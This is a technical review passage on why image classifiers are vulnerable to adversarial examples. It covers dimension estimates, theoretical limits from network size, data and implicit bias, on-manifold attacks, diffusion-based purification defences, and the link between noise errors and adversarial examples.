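The search begins with noise, which varies equally in every direction, and this could inflate the result. For N samples of pure noise, the participation ratio should be about

D / (1 + D/N).

With the million samples used for CIFAR-10, this gives about 3,063. For ImageNet it gives about 130,800, if the number of samples was the same. The reported values for ordinary networks, about 3,060 and over 130,000, are very close to these, so the starting noise alone can account for them.

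This happens because an ordinary network needs only a tiny change to noise before it is 90% confident of any class. The samples are still essentially the noise from which they started. If the search had started from photographs, the samples would have stayed close to photographs, and the same class of the same network would probably have had a participation ratio near 10. The figure of 3,060 is therefore not a property of the class alone. (For CLIP at 32×32 pixels, the ratio of 2,650 is well below that of pure noise, so the search must have changed the images more.)

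The measurement still shows that each class comes close to almost every noise image. But a classifier with ten labels has to divide the noise among them. Noise fills the cube evenly, so the geometry behind the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies in full here. If a label covers a tenth of the cube, at least 89% of noise images are within a distance of 1 of that label's region. A network could avoid this by making only low-confidence predictions on noise, but ordinary networks evidently don't.

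The word "dimension" is also misleading. A network's output changes continuously, so if it is more than 90% confident about an image, it is also more than 90% confident about every image close enough to it. The set of such images therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, whether or not the network is robust. Much the same is true of the set of images a person would call a cat, because a photograph of a cat with a little noise still shows a cat. The photographs in a data set are only a small part of these images.

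The participation ratio is less affected by this problem than the nearest-neighbour estimate. If photographs have a ratio of 10 and each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the ratio only to about 13. The contrast between spread-out samples and photographs is real, although the number depends on the sampling.

### Eighteen networks and the direction of cause

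Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found that networks with higher robust accuracy had classes of lower dimension. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250 and nearest-neighbour estimates of about 150, both still well above the values for photographs. ImageNet networks showed the same trend. In one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the samples for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and they looked like those animals.

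The starting noise can't explain this trend, since every search began the same way. But the trend could arise even if low dimension doesn't cause robustness. In a robust network, the search has to change the noise much more before the network becomes confident. If those changes are mostly in relatively few directions, they dominate the variance and lower the ratio.

Uniform noise in 3,072 dimensions has a total variance of 256. If the search adds a variance of 300, spread over 100 directions, the participation ratio falls from 3,072 to about 320. If it adds only 1, the ratio hardly changes. A low ratio may therefore be another sign that the class is far from the noise, and distance from a class is close to what robustness means.

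The fixed 90% threshold adds to the problem. Robust networks usually give only 60% to 70% probability to CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. The samples that pass the threshold for a robust network are therefore more extreme than most real images of the class. Scaling up all of the network's scores would enlarge the set of inputs that pass without making the network less robust.

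One network in the comparison had a robust accuracy of 43%, although the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. A network can therefore be considerably robust even when the measured dimension is in the thousands.

None of these networks was trained to lower the dimension of its classes. Salvatore and colleagues see this as support for their hypothesis, because the correlation appeared anyway. But it also means dimension and robustness could both result from adversarial training. A better test would penalise the participation ratio during training, without using attacked images, and then run AutoAttack on the trained network. If the ratio fell but robust accuracy stayed near zero, low dimension would be a by-product of robustness and not its cause.

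## The view that stable networks exist but training does not find them

Even where a robust classifier exists, as in Pal and colleagues' theorem, training may not find it. Some researchers think this is the main problem, but they disagree about why it happens. The developer may have chosen a network too small to represent the solution, or collected too few examples to identify it. Gradient descent may also produce a fragile network even though a robust one of the same size exists.

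### A network too small for its data

*The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves that for some problems every accurate network of a fixed size is unstable, although a larger network can be both accurate and stable.

The order of the choices in their theorem matters. It covers uncountably many problems, in which an input has d ≥ 2 values between 0 and 1 and a label of 0 or 1. For each problem and every attack size ε, however small, there are distributions of inputs for which the rest holds. Now choose any shape of ReLU network, with N₁, N₂, … neurons in its hidden layers, a probability of failure τ, and a whole number q. Then draw r training examples and s validation examples, where

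r + s ≥ C · max( τ⁻³, (q·(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)⋯)^(3/2) )

and C is a constant. With probability above 1 − τ, some network of the chosen shape labels all these examples correctly. But every network of that shape errs on at least q of them after one shared change, which is smaller than ε and affects at most two input values. A larger network is right on all the examples and on everything within an L-infinity distance of (C·max(r, s)/τ)⁻⁴ of them.

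In one of these problems, the label depends only on which stripe the first input value falls in. Stripe k covers the values between 1/(k+1) and 1/k, so the stripes get narrower towards zero. Odd stripes have label 0 and even stripes have label 1. Each stripe contains one possible input, whose second value is 0 in an odd stripe and a tiny number δ in an even one. A small network can therefore get every example right by dividing the second value by δ, without using the first.

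An attacker then subtracts δ from the second value of the inputs in even stripes, which puts all the inputs on one line. Along a line, a ReLU network's output consists of at most (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)⋯ straight pieces, and each piece can cross the threshold between the labels only once. If the labels alternate more times than there are pieces, the network must misclassify some unaltered inputs from odd stripes or some altered inputs from even ones. The second value is a non-robust feature much like those of Ilyas and colleagues, as Bastounis and colleagues point out.

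The theorem guarantees fewer failures than its wording suggests. The constant C in the proof is about 4 million, so for a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the theorem guarantees only 39 different vulnerable examples out of a trillion. Such a network could also learn the 100 widest stripes and ignore the second value. With the probabilities used in the proof, it would be right on about 95% of inputs, and no change to the second value would fool it, so it would gain a lot of stability by giving up the last 5% of accuracy.

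The larger network has a similar weakness. It ignores the second value, so it resists the attack in the theorem. But with a trillion examples, half of them for training, and a failure probability of 2%, it is guaranteed to resist all other changes only up to a size of about 10⁻⁸⁰, which is too small a change to a typical pixel value for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin list the theorem's data as "specific", and nobody has shown that photographs contain such endlessly alternating stripes. The theorem also allows a stable network if its size grows with the data, and developers tend to choose larger networks for larger datasets. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can't cure instability while the architecture stays fixed. That follows for the problems they construct, but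 not for image recognition in general.

### Smooth fits need more parameters

The second limit also concerns size, but it applies to much more ordinary data. A network interpolates its training data if it fits every example exactly. This usually takes about as many parameters as there are examples, since each example gives one equation to satisfy. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a smooth fit needs many more when the labels are noisy. For n examples with d values each and a model with p parameters, the Lipschitz constant L must satisfy, up to constants and logarithms,

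L ≥ (γ/σ) · √(nd/p),

where σ² is the noise in the labels and γ is how far the training error lies below it. Keeping L constant therefore takes about nd parameters, or d times as many as interpolation alone.

With 1,000 examples of 100 values each, 1,000 parameters may be enough to fit the data, but L is then at least about 10 (taking γ/σ and the constants as 1). The bound falls to 2 with 25,000 parameters and to 1 with 100,000. A simple construction shows that about 100,000 parameters are enough. It puts a smooth bump at each example, with the height of its label, that fades to zero before the next example. Each bump takes 100 numbers for its position and one for its height, so the 1,000 bumps take 101,000.

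The proof uses concentration of measure again. In high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all inputs. To fit random labels, it must be near +1 at about half of the examples and near −1 at the rest. The chance that any one function does this is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

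The law requires that the data satisfy isoperimetry (the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant) or be a mixture of groups that do. Later work relaxes these assumptions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that researchers have extended the law to common classification losses, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it to networks with several outputs and to examples that depend on one another.

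Bubeck and Sellke suggest, with many caveats, that robust ImageNet models may need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. The result depends heavily on the value used for d, the dimension of the data. They used a value about a hundred times smaller than the pixel count, to account for the data manifold. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions for ImageNet. Multiplying 40 by ImageNet's 14 million images gives 5.6 × 10⁸ parameters, which those networks already had. They warn that a low-dimensional manifold can behave as if it had more dimensions, so neither figure is reliable.

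Smaller models can avoid the law's limit if training stops before they fit the noise. Nakkiran's network on black and white images, for example, was robust until it fit the noise. A model with nd parameters can be smooth, but the law doesn't guarantee that training will produce a smooth one.

Extra parameters eventually stop helping, too. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, show that for some data in a bounded space, L must be at least of order n^(1/d) for an interpolating function of any size. This is because examples with different labels become so crowded that the function has to change steeply between them. With a million examples, n^(1/d) is 1,000 in two dimensions but only about 2 in 20, so crowding matters only when n is enormous compared with the dimension.

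### Robustness can take more examples

Even a large network may have too little training data to learn a robust classifier. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes whose inputs, each with d values, follow Gaussian distributions with means θ and −θ. The length of θ is √d, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with an error of at most 1%. To keep the error that low under L-infinity attacks of size ε, about ε²√d examples are enough when ε is between about d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. No learning algorithm can do so with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples.

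Suppose an input has 10,000 values. In one class, each value is +1 or −1 according to a fixed pattern, and in the other class all the signs are reversed. Every value also has noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner with a single example can use that example as the weights of a linear classifier. The score for the correct class averages 10,000, and fewer than one new input in 10,000 gets the wrong label. But changing each value by 0.5 in the worst direction lowers that score by about 20,300, so nearly every attack succeeds.

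If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,800 and almost always fails. Weights learned from a single example are mostly noise. This hardly affects ordinary inputs, because their own noise is unrelated to the noise in the weights, but an attacker can change an input to line up with that noise.

The lower bound holds for every algorithm because the attacker can exploit what the learner doesn't know. After a few examples, every value in the learner's best guess at the class pattern is close to zero. The attacker can therefore shift an input by that guess, which makes the two classes look the same to any learner that has seen only those examples, even one with a better network or more computing power.

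Prior knowledge about the data can reduce the number of examples needed for robustness, though. Schmidt and colleagues also consider inputs whose values are all +1 or −1. One example again gives good ordinary accuracy, and a linear classifier again needs many more to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds every value to the nearer of +1 and −1, it undoes any attack that changes each value by less than 1, and one example is enough for robustness too. MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of digits needed for robust training. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Robustness on MNIST is therefore partly a result of how easily thresholding removes changes to its pixels.

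The additional examples don't all need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into how often the prediction changes under attack and how often it is wrong on clean inputs. Only the second part depends on labels, so a developer can reduce the first with unlabelled images.

However, more data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves this for Gaussian and binary models like these, and identifies whether and when the gap starts to shrink.

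### Gradient descent can choose the fragile network

Even when a network is large enough, its training data may allow both robust and fragile solutions. The survey of inevitability results describes a 2023 theorem in which two networks of the same design have perfect accuracy and arbitrarily close weights, but one is stable and the other is unstable. The training method then affects which one a developer gets. Researchers call a method's tendency to reach certain solutions without being told to its implicit bias.

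Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study this bias in two-layer ReLU networks. They consider gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once it classifies all the training examples correctly under the logistic loss, earlier theorems imply that the direction of its weights approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for

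minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i,

where θ now stands for all the weights, N for the network's output and yᵢ for the label, +1 or −1. In effect, training looks for small weights that still separate the examples. In a linear classifier, this also puts the boundary as far as possible from the examples. In a network with a hidden layer, it may not.

Suppose there are 200 training images, half in each class, all perpendicular to one another, and each has 10,000 values and a length of 100. One solution has two hidden neurons, one for each class, whose weights are proportional to the average of that class's images. Another has 200 hidden neurons, each of which outputs zero unless the input is close to one particular image. The first needs ½‖θ‖² of only 0.2, while the second needs about 200, mainly because each neuron has a large negative constant that keeps its output at zero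 for other inputs.

A change of length 7 can flip the averaging network's label for any training image, while the other network needs a change of more than 25. With 3,200 images, a change of about 1.8 is enough to flip the averaging network's labels, but changes of up to 25 still don't flip the other network's. Averaging makes the weights smaller, but it also lets an attacker combine small changes towards every image of the opposite class.

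Vardi and colleagues prove that every solution of the conditions is fragile in this way if the images are nearly perpendicular and there are few enough of them. If m is the number of images and each class has a fixed share, a perturbation of order √(d/m) along

Σ yᵢxᵢ

flips every training label, with its sign depending on the class. The width of the network and its starting weights make no difference, so this is not the fragility caused by weights left at their initial values. The perturbation depends only on the training set, which explains why it fools different networks trained on the same images. It doesn't explain transfer between networks trained on different images, such as those of Szegedy and colleagues, because perpendicular sets would give perpendicular perturbations.

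Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, fill that gap by assuming that the data form clusters. Their perturbation depends on the distribution of the clusters, not on the particular training set, and it works on new inputs from the clusters however many training examples there are. The trained network classifies ordinary test inputs well, but changes much smaller than √d can make it misclassify them, although a network exists that is robust to changes of order √d.

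The theorem requires the clusters to be few and their centres nearly perpendicular. For inputs the size of an ImageNet photograph, its exact condition fails even for two clusters if inputs lie about as far from their cluster's centre as the centre lies from zero. If the inputs in each cluster are almost identical, the condition allows about 300 clusters with exactly perpendicular centres. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that gradient descent can fail to find a robust solution that exists, but weaker evidence that this happens with photographs.

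### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Another possibility is that no network is both highly accurate and robust, so no training method could find one. According to the survey, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proves this for any classifier on a particular high-dimensional distribution.

The conflict can arise in the earlier example of an image with 10,000 weak values, which together give the right label 99.9% of the time. Suppose the image also has one strong value, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. An attacker can make the weak values look exactly like those of the other class by shifting each one by 0.06.

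A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a tenth of the images whose strong value is misleading, so it must usually follow the weak values when they disagree with the strong one. After the attack, an image with a correct strong value looks just like an image of the other class with a misleading one. The classifier therefore gets at least 90% of those images wrong, and its robust accuracy is at most 9%. A classifier that used only the strong value would be 90% accurate with or without the attack.

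The conflict arises because the classes overlap. If every input of class A is at least 2r away from every input of class B, there is a simple classifier that is always right and withstands every change smaller than r. It uses the score

s(x) = ½ · (distance from x to class B − distance from x to class A).

The score is at least r throughout class A and at most −r throughout class B, and moving an input changes the score by no more than the distance moved. As Schmidt and colleagues note, people still recognise most adversarial images easily, which suggests that the classes people see in photographs are separated at the usual perturbation budgets. If so, the task doesn't force a conflict between accuracy and robustness. A learner may still fail to find the right boundary, as in the Gaussian example, where one training example is not enough even though the classes barely overlap.

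### What would remove each limit

| Cause of fragility | More data | More parameters | A different training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network too small for the pattern | Makes it worse | Helps if size grows with the data | Doesn't help at a fixed size |
| Noisy labels fitted with too few parameters | Makes it worse | Helps, unless the examples are too crowded | Helps if it stops before fitting the noise |
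| Too few examples | Helps | Doesn't help | Helps only with the right prior knowledge |
| Implicit bias of gradient flow | Doesn't help in the clustered model | Doesn't help | Could help |
| Overlapping classes | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Can only trade accuracy for robustness |

Data and parameters may have to grow together. In the Gaussian case, 25 training examples gave the robustness that a single example could not. If a network also has to fit noisy labels, Bubeck and Sellke's law implies that with 25 times as many examples it needs about 25 times as many parameters to keep the same bound on smoothness. A developer who adds only data could then be limited by the number of parameters instead.

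Adversarial training is the obvious candidate for overcoming the implicit bias, because it penalises networks that misclassify slightly altered inputs. The theorems of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues concern ordinary training, so they leave open whether adversarial training would find the robust network.

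## Do adversarial inputs leave the data distribution?

If training leaves some directions unconstrained, successful attacks should move images away from the data, and an attacker restricted to realistic images should rarely succeed. If networks rely on fragile but useful features, an attack may instead produce an image that the training distribution could have generated. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak pixel values, shifting every value by 0.06 turns an image of one class into an ordinary image of the other. The geometric argument also allows errors within the data distribution, and the attack that Gilmer and colleagues used in *Adversarial Spheres* never left the sphere from which they drew their training points. Amplification and superposition don't imply that adversarial inputs lie either inside or outside the data distribution.

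Finding out where attacks land could therefore help to decide between the explanations, but "leaving the distribution" can mean several things.

### Three meanings of "off-distribution"

An input is off the support if the distribution assigns zero probability to some small region around it. An input on the support can still have low density, which means inputs like it occur much less often than typical ones. A set of inputs can also be very rare as a whole even if every input in it has the same density as typical inputs.

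Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values drawn from a standard normal distribution, plus a corner pixel that is always 0. An attacker who raises the corner pixel to 0.01 moves the image outside the support. If the camera instead adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to that pixel, the same attack produces an image on the support, because a normal distribution gives every value some density. But the density is lower than at a corner value of 0 by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The images look the same to a person in both cases.

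Suppose also that the network errs whenever the first pixel value exceeds 5, which happens in about one image in 3.5 million. The attacker can raise this value from 0 to just over 5 and shrink the other 9,999 by about 0.1%, so that the image keeps its length of about 100. For these pixels the density depends only on the length, so the attacked image has the same density as the original and is still within the support. But it belongs to a set that contains almost no ordinary images. The same is true of the errors on the spheres.

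An input can also have high density without being typical of the distribution. The image with the highest density in this example is all zeros, but no image drawn from the distribution would look like that.

If the data manifold has no thickness, almost any change to an image, including random noise that ordinary networks handle well, moves it off the manifold. Being off the manifold therefore can't explain an error by itself. A useful test has to compare attacks with random changes of the same size.

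### Distance to a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided the problem of an unknown manifold by generating their own images. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. The letter, the font and six numbers for the transformation determine each 28×28 image. They measured how far an attacked image was from the manifold by keeping its letter and font fixed and searching for the transformation that produced the closest image.

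They also used EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters similar to MNIST. The manifold of EMNIST images is unknown, so they approximated it near each image with the flat space spanned by that image's 50 nearest neighbours.

For the generated letters, the closest point on the manifold to an adversarial example was almost always the original image. The example's distance from the manifold was nearly the full length of the perturbation, so the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold. The result for EMNIST was similar. Stutz and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples have zero probability under the data distribution, a stronger claim than the earlier one that they have low probability.

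However, as with the splits by Shamir and colleagues, the large number of off-manifold directions could explain this by itself. A random perturbation typically has 99.6% of its length perpendicular to the manifold when six of the 784 directions are manifold directions, and about 97% when 50 are.

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. A well-trained network has a loss close to zero on the manifold, so the loss hardly changes along it and the gradient should point away from it. But this argument holds only if the loss is exactly constant along the manifold. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss lies along the same line as the gradient of the network's score, however small the loss is. So if the score varies along the manifold, the loss gradient has a component along it too.

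### Errors on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues then looked for errors on the manifold. For the letters, they changed the transformation instead of the pixels. For the other collections, they trained a separate generative model for each class and altered the short codes from which that model produces images. They counted a result as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the network misclassified it and the original label was still the most probable under the data distribution.

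Such errors exist, but they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes also looked meaningful. For example, one attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8.

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images to see how these errors relate to ordinary mistakes. As more data lowered the test error, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. The link between test error and on-manifold attacks was clear for the letters and EMNIST and weaker for Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate. Training on on-manifold attacks also lowered the test error, especially when there were few training images. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold errors are generalisation errors.

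This fits the view that training leaves directions unconstrained, since more images from the same manifold would provide little information about inputs off it. It is also consistent with the features view, because a fragile feature that predicts the label stays useful however many images are in the training set, so ordinary attacks would keep working.

The definition of an on-manifold adversarial example also excludes some attacks on features. When an attacker shifts the 10,000 weak pixel values, the new image most probably belongs to the other class under the data distribution. Its true label has therefore changed under the definition, although a person would see no difference. An experiment using this definition can't count such cases as evidence for the features view.

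### Attacks through a generative model

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, reached a different conclusion. They report that approximately on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. In their main experiments, they ran PGD on the codes of a generative model and compared it with ordinary PGD on the pixels. The networks kept the following accuracies:

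| Images | Ordinary network, pixel attack | Ordinary network, code attack | Adversarially trained network, pixel attack | Adversarially trained network, code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.9% | 10.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.3% | 0.3% | 27.3% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.0% | 0.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Against ordinary networks, the code attack was stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Against adversarially trained networks, it was stronger on all four datasets, but those networks had been trained only against pixel attacks. Conversely, a CIFAR-10 network trained against code attacks kept 26.7% accuracy under code attacks but only 3.2% under pixel attacks. The two attacks therefore seem to exploit different weaknesses.

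The comparison doesn't show which weakness is greater, because the two attacks' budgets are in different units. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each value by up to 8/255, while the code attack could change each entry by up to 0.1, with no limit on how much the picture changed. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting images were not close to the originals.

Their generative model was also too weak to define the manifold for CIFAR-10. They report that small changes to the code blurred the model's images. A blurred image is in the model's range but may lie off the manifold of real photographs, so misclassifying it isn't necessarily an on-manifold failure. They also don't report how accurately the networks classified reconstructed images without an attack, so some of the lost accuracy could come from the reconstruction alone. For ImageNet they used a better generative model,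 and there both attacks left ordinary networks with almost no accuracy.

A second experiment avoids the mismatch in budgets. Xiao and colleagues restricted L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 to the 500 principal components with the most variance, or to the 500 with the least. An ordinary network kept 12% accuracy against the high-variance attacks and 22% against the low-variance ones, compared with about 5% when the attack could use all 3,072 components.

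The space spanned by these 500 components is not the data manifold. If photographs vary locally in only about 20 directions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, nearly all directions in that space still lead off the manifold. But the result is evidence against a simple version of the low-variance explanation, because ordinary networks are very fragile even in directions where the training images vary a lot.

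### Pulling inputs back towards the data

If attacks work by leaving the manifold, moving an attacked image back to it before classification should restore the right answer. Researchers call this defence purification. Two early systems, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, used generative models to do it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated this kind of defence in 2018, as Kindermans and Staats (2022) recount in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. Kindermans and Staats still think the idea is sound and blame its failures on the difficulty of learning a good manifold.

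Diffusion models revived the approach because they generate much better images. DiffPure adds noise to an attacked image, which should drown out the perturbation, and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) cites later evaluations that put it at about 46%.

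Much of the apparent robustness came from randomness. The purifier draws new noise each time it runs, so an attacker computes the gradient for one set of draws and then faces another. Attackers usually compensate by averaging the gradient over many draws. Yuezhang and Wei instead gave the attacker the same draws the defence would use. In their tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 71.9% under PGD with new draws, 59.3% with averaged gradients and 23.7% with the same draws. On ImageNet, giving the attacker the same draws lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

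A real attacker can't know the random draws in advance, so 23.7% probably understates how well the defence would work in practice. But it is the better figure for testing the manifold account, because it excludes the protection that comes from unpredictable draws and measures only the effect of purification on the image.

Yuezhang and Wei also found that purification moved images further from the clean originals, raising the average L2 distance from about 1.1 to 3.6. This doesn't refute the manifold account, since a purified image could be a different but equally natural picture of the same thing. As a group, the purified images did become statistically more similar to clean ones, but across different purifiers, greater similarity did not reliably go with greater robustness.

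The amount by which a purifier shrinks small changes was a better guide. With the random draws fixed, two slightly different inputs end up much closer together than they started. Adding noise for 10 steps shrank small random changes to 55% of their size, and accuracy under attack was 0.1%. Adding it for 150 steps shrank them to 20%, and accuracy was 35.3%. Yuezhang and Wei propose that an attack still works if what remains of it is large enough to reach the classifier's boundary. On this account, the purifier has much the same effect as reducing the attacker's perturbation budget.

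One argument is that diffusion models shrink off-manifold changes and largely preserve changes along the manifold. If so, the partial recovery supports the manifold account. But the shrinkage was measured with random noise, which is almost entirely off-manifold, so the measurements don't show what happens to changes along the manifold. This matters because a purifier that shrank every change would improve robustness whether or not the manifold account is right.

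More recently, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers usually smooth or redirect a perturbation and rarely restore the original input. Evaluations of newer diffusion defences still rely on averaged gradients. *NADD* (2026), for example, averages over 20 draws. In Yuezhang and Wei's tests, the averaged attack had a correlation of only 0.17 with the attack tailored to the actual draws. We therefore can't use robust accuracies measured this way to determine how much of the perturbation a purifier has removed.

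### An experiment that could decide

Kindermans and Staats came closest to a decisive test. They generated 60×60 pictures of curves and trained a ResNet-34 to classify whether each curve crosses itself. A computer can calculate the right answer for any curve, so they could check whether an attack had changed the true label. After training on 66 million different pictures, the network reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones.

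They first attacked the numbers that define the curves, using nine budgets, the largest 256 times the smallest. The most effective of these attacks still left accuracy at 94.8%, and the remaining errors tended to be on curves that people also find difficult. A pixel attack with an L2 norm of only 0.15 reduced accuracy to 12.86% and succeeded on easy curves as well as hard ones. This is the strongest evidence that a standard network can be fragile mainly off the manifold.

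Kindermans and Staats then trained the network on pictures with random noise added to each pixel. This spreads the training data into the space around the manifold, and accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%. Training on random noise had barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues, but their attack was 28 times as long as the noise's typical movement in any one direction, compared with only about twice as long here.

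The improvement doesn't by itself confirm the manifold account, because noise also hides faint features that a small attack could reverse. Even after this training, PGD perturbations caused more errors than random noise of the same length, although both kinds of image were equally likely under the noise distribution. The remaining errors therefore make up a small share of noisy images, even though each one is as likely as any other image the same distance from the original.

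The attacks on the ordinary network still need to be carefully split into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Kindermans and Staats split only the attacks on the noise-trained network, and report without figures that most of the attacks' strength came from the off-manifold part. This could again be because far more dimensions lie off the manifold than on it. The generator draws each picture from 100 points in the plane, so its manifold has at most 200 dimensions, while the pixel space has 3,600. A random change would therefore have, on average, at least 94% of its squared length off the manifold.

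The split itself is straightforward when the generator is known. As *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) explains, a small change r lies along the manifold if

r = Jη

for some change η to the code, where J is the Jacobian of the generator. The gradient of the network's score then has a part g_on of this form and a perpendicular part g_off. For n pixels and a manifold of k dimensions, the useful comparison is the squared slope per direction:

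R = ( ‖g_off‖² / (n − k) ) ÷ ( ‖g_on‖² / k ).

If R is close to 1, the network is about equally sensitive to both kinds of direction, and attacks leave the manifold only because more directions lead off it than along it. If training leaves the network unusually sensitive to off-manifold directions, R should be well above 1. The approximate splits by Shamir and colleagues imply values of roughly 0.3 for MNIST, 1.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.7 for ImageNet, but their autoencoders were too inaccurate to show which explanation is right.

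The experimenter should measure R on pictures far from the true boundary, because near it a network should respond to changes along the manifold. Attacks restricted to the manifold, to the perpendicular directions and to random sets of k directions should all have the same pixel budget and search equally hard. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022), for example, compared the worst change found along the manifold with a randomly chosen perpendicular one, which makes the perpendicular directions look safer than they are.

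The experimenter could test the features view on the same data by adding a faint pattern to the pictures, one that predicts the label, and training a second network on them. If attacks on this network mostly reversed the pattern, the network would be fragile because of something it had correctly learned from the data. If they mostly left the pattern intact and R was high, unconstrained directions would be the better explanation.

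## Are attacks, random noise and natural shift one weakness?

The location of an adversarial example doesn't show whether it is a special kind of failure. A network that errs under a tiny, carefully chosen change may also err on noisy pictures and on photographs from a new source, and all three failures could have one cause. If they do, engineers can look for the weakness with random tests that take little computation, and whatever reduces one kind of error should reduce the others. Otherwise, each kind needs its own test and remedy.

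### From noise errors to the nearest error

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue for a single cause. They consider all the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. An attacker looks for the one nearest to a given image, while a test with random noise estimates how common they are around that image.

If the decision boundary is flat, each of these quantities determines the other. Suppose the boundary is at distance d from a correctly classified image, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label. That part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The noisy image gets the wrong label when this part exceeds d, so the error rate μ is

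μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below z.

If a classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, away from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, which is 24 times the distance to the nearest error. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would only increase that distance to 0.48.

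Networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error, at distance d. In several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images fell close to the line d = 2.33σ. An adversarially trained network departed most from this line, with its nearest errors further away than the formula predicts. On this evidence, adversarial examples are about as close as we would expect from the errors in noise.

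Ford and colleagues also apply a theorem, based on concentration of measure, that holds for a boundary of any shape. It shows that at least half of the noisy copies must lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound applies to the noisy copies, not the clean image. Suppose a classifier errs only on images more than 5.71 away from the clean image. About 1% of noisy CIFAR-10 copies at σ = 0.1 are that far away, yet no attack on the clean image shorter than 5.71 can succeed. The link between noise and attacks on clean images is therefore an observation about particular networks, and it has exceptions. For example, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small attacks but does no better in noise than an ordinary network.

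### Classifiers that only seem stable

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, start from the apparently opposite observation that many networks keep the right label under random changes far larger than the attacks that fool them.

In their main model, the inputs of each class lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The centres of the two balls are 2ε apart, and the classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between them. If ε is small, the balls overlap almost completely. But in high dimensions, concentration of measure puts nearly every input about ε from the boundary, on the correct side.

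They prove that as n grows, three probabilities approach 1 exponentially fast: that the classifier labels an input correctly, that an attack only slightly longer than ε can change the label, and that a random change of a fixed length does not change the label. The gradient gives the best direction for the attack, and a change that pushes one input clearly across the boundary will probably do the same to other inputs of the same class.

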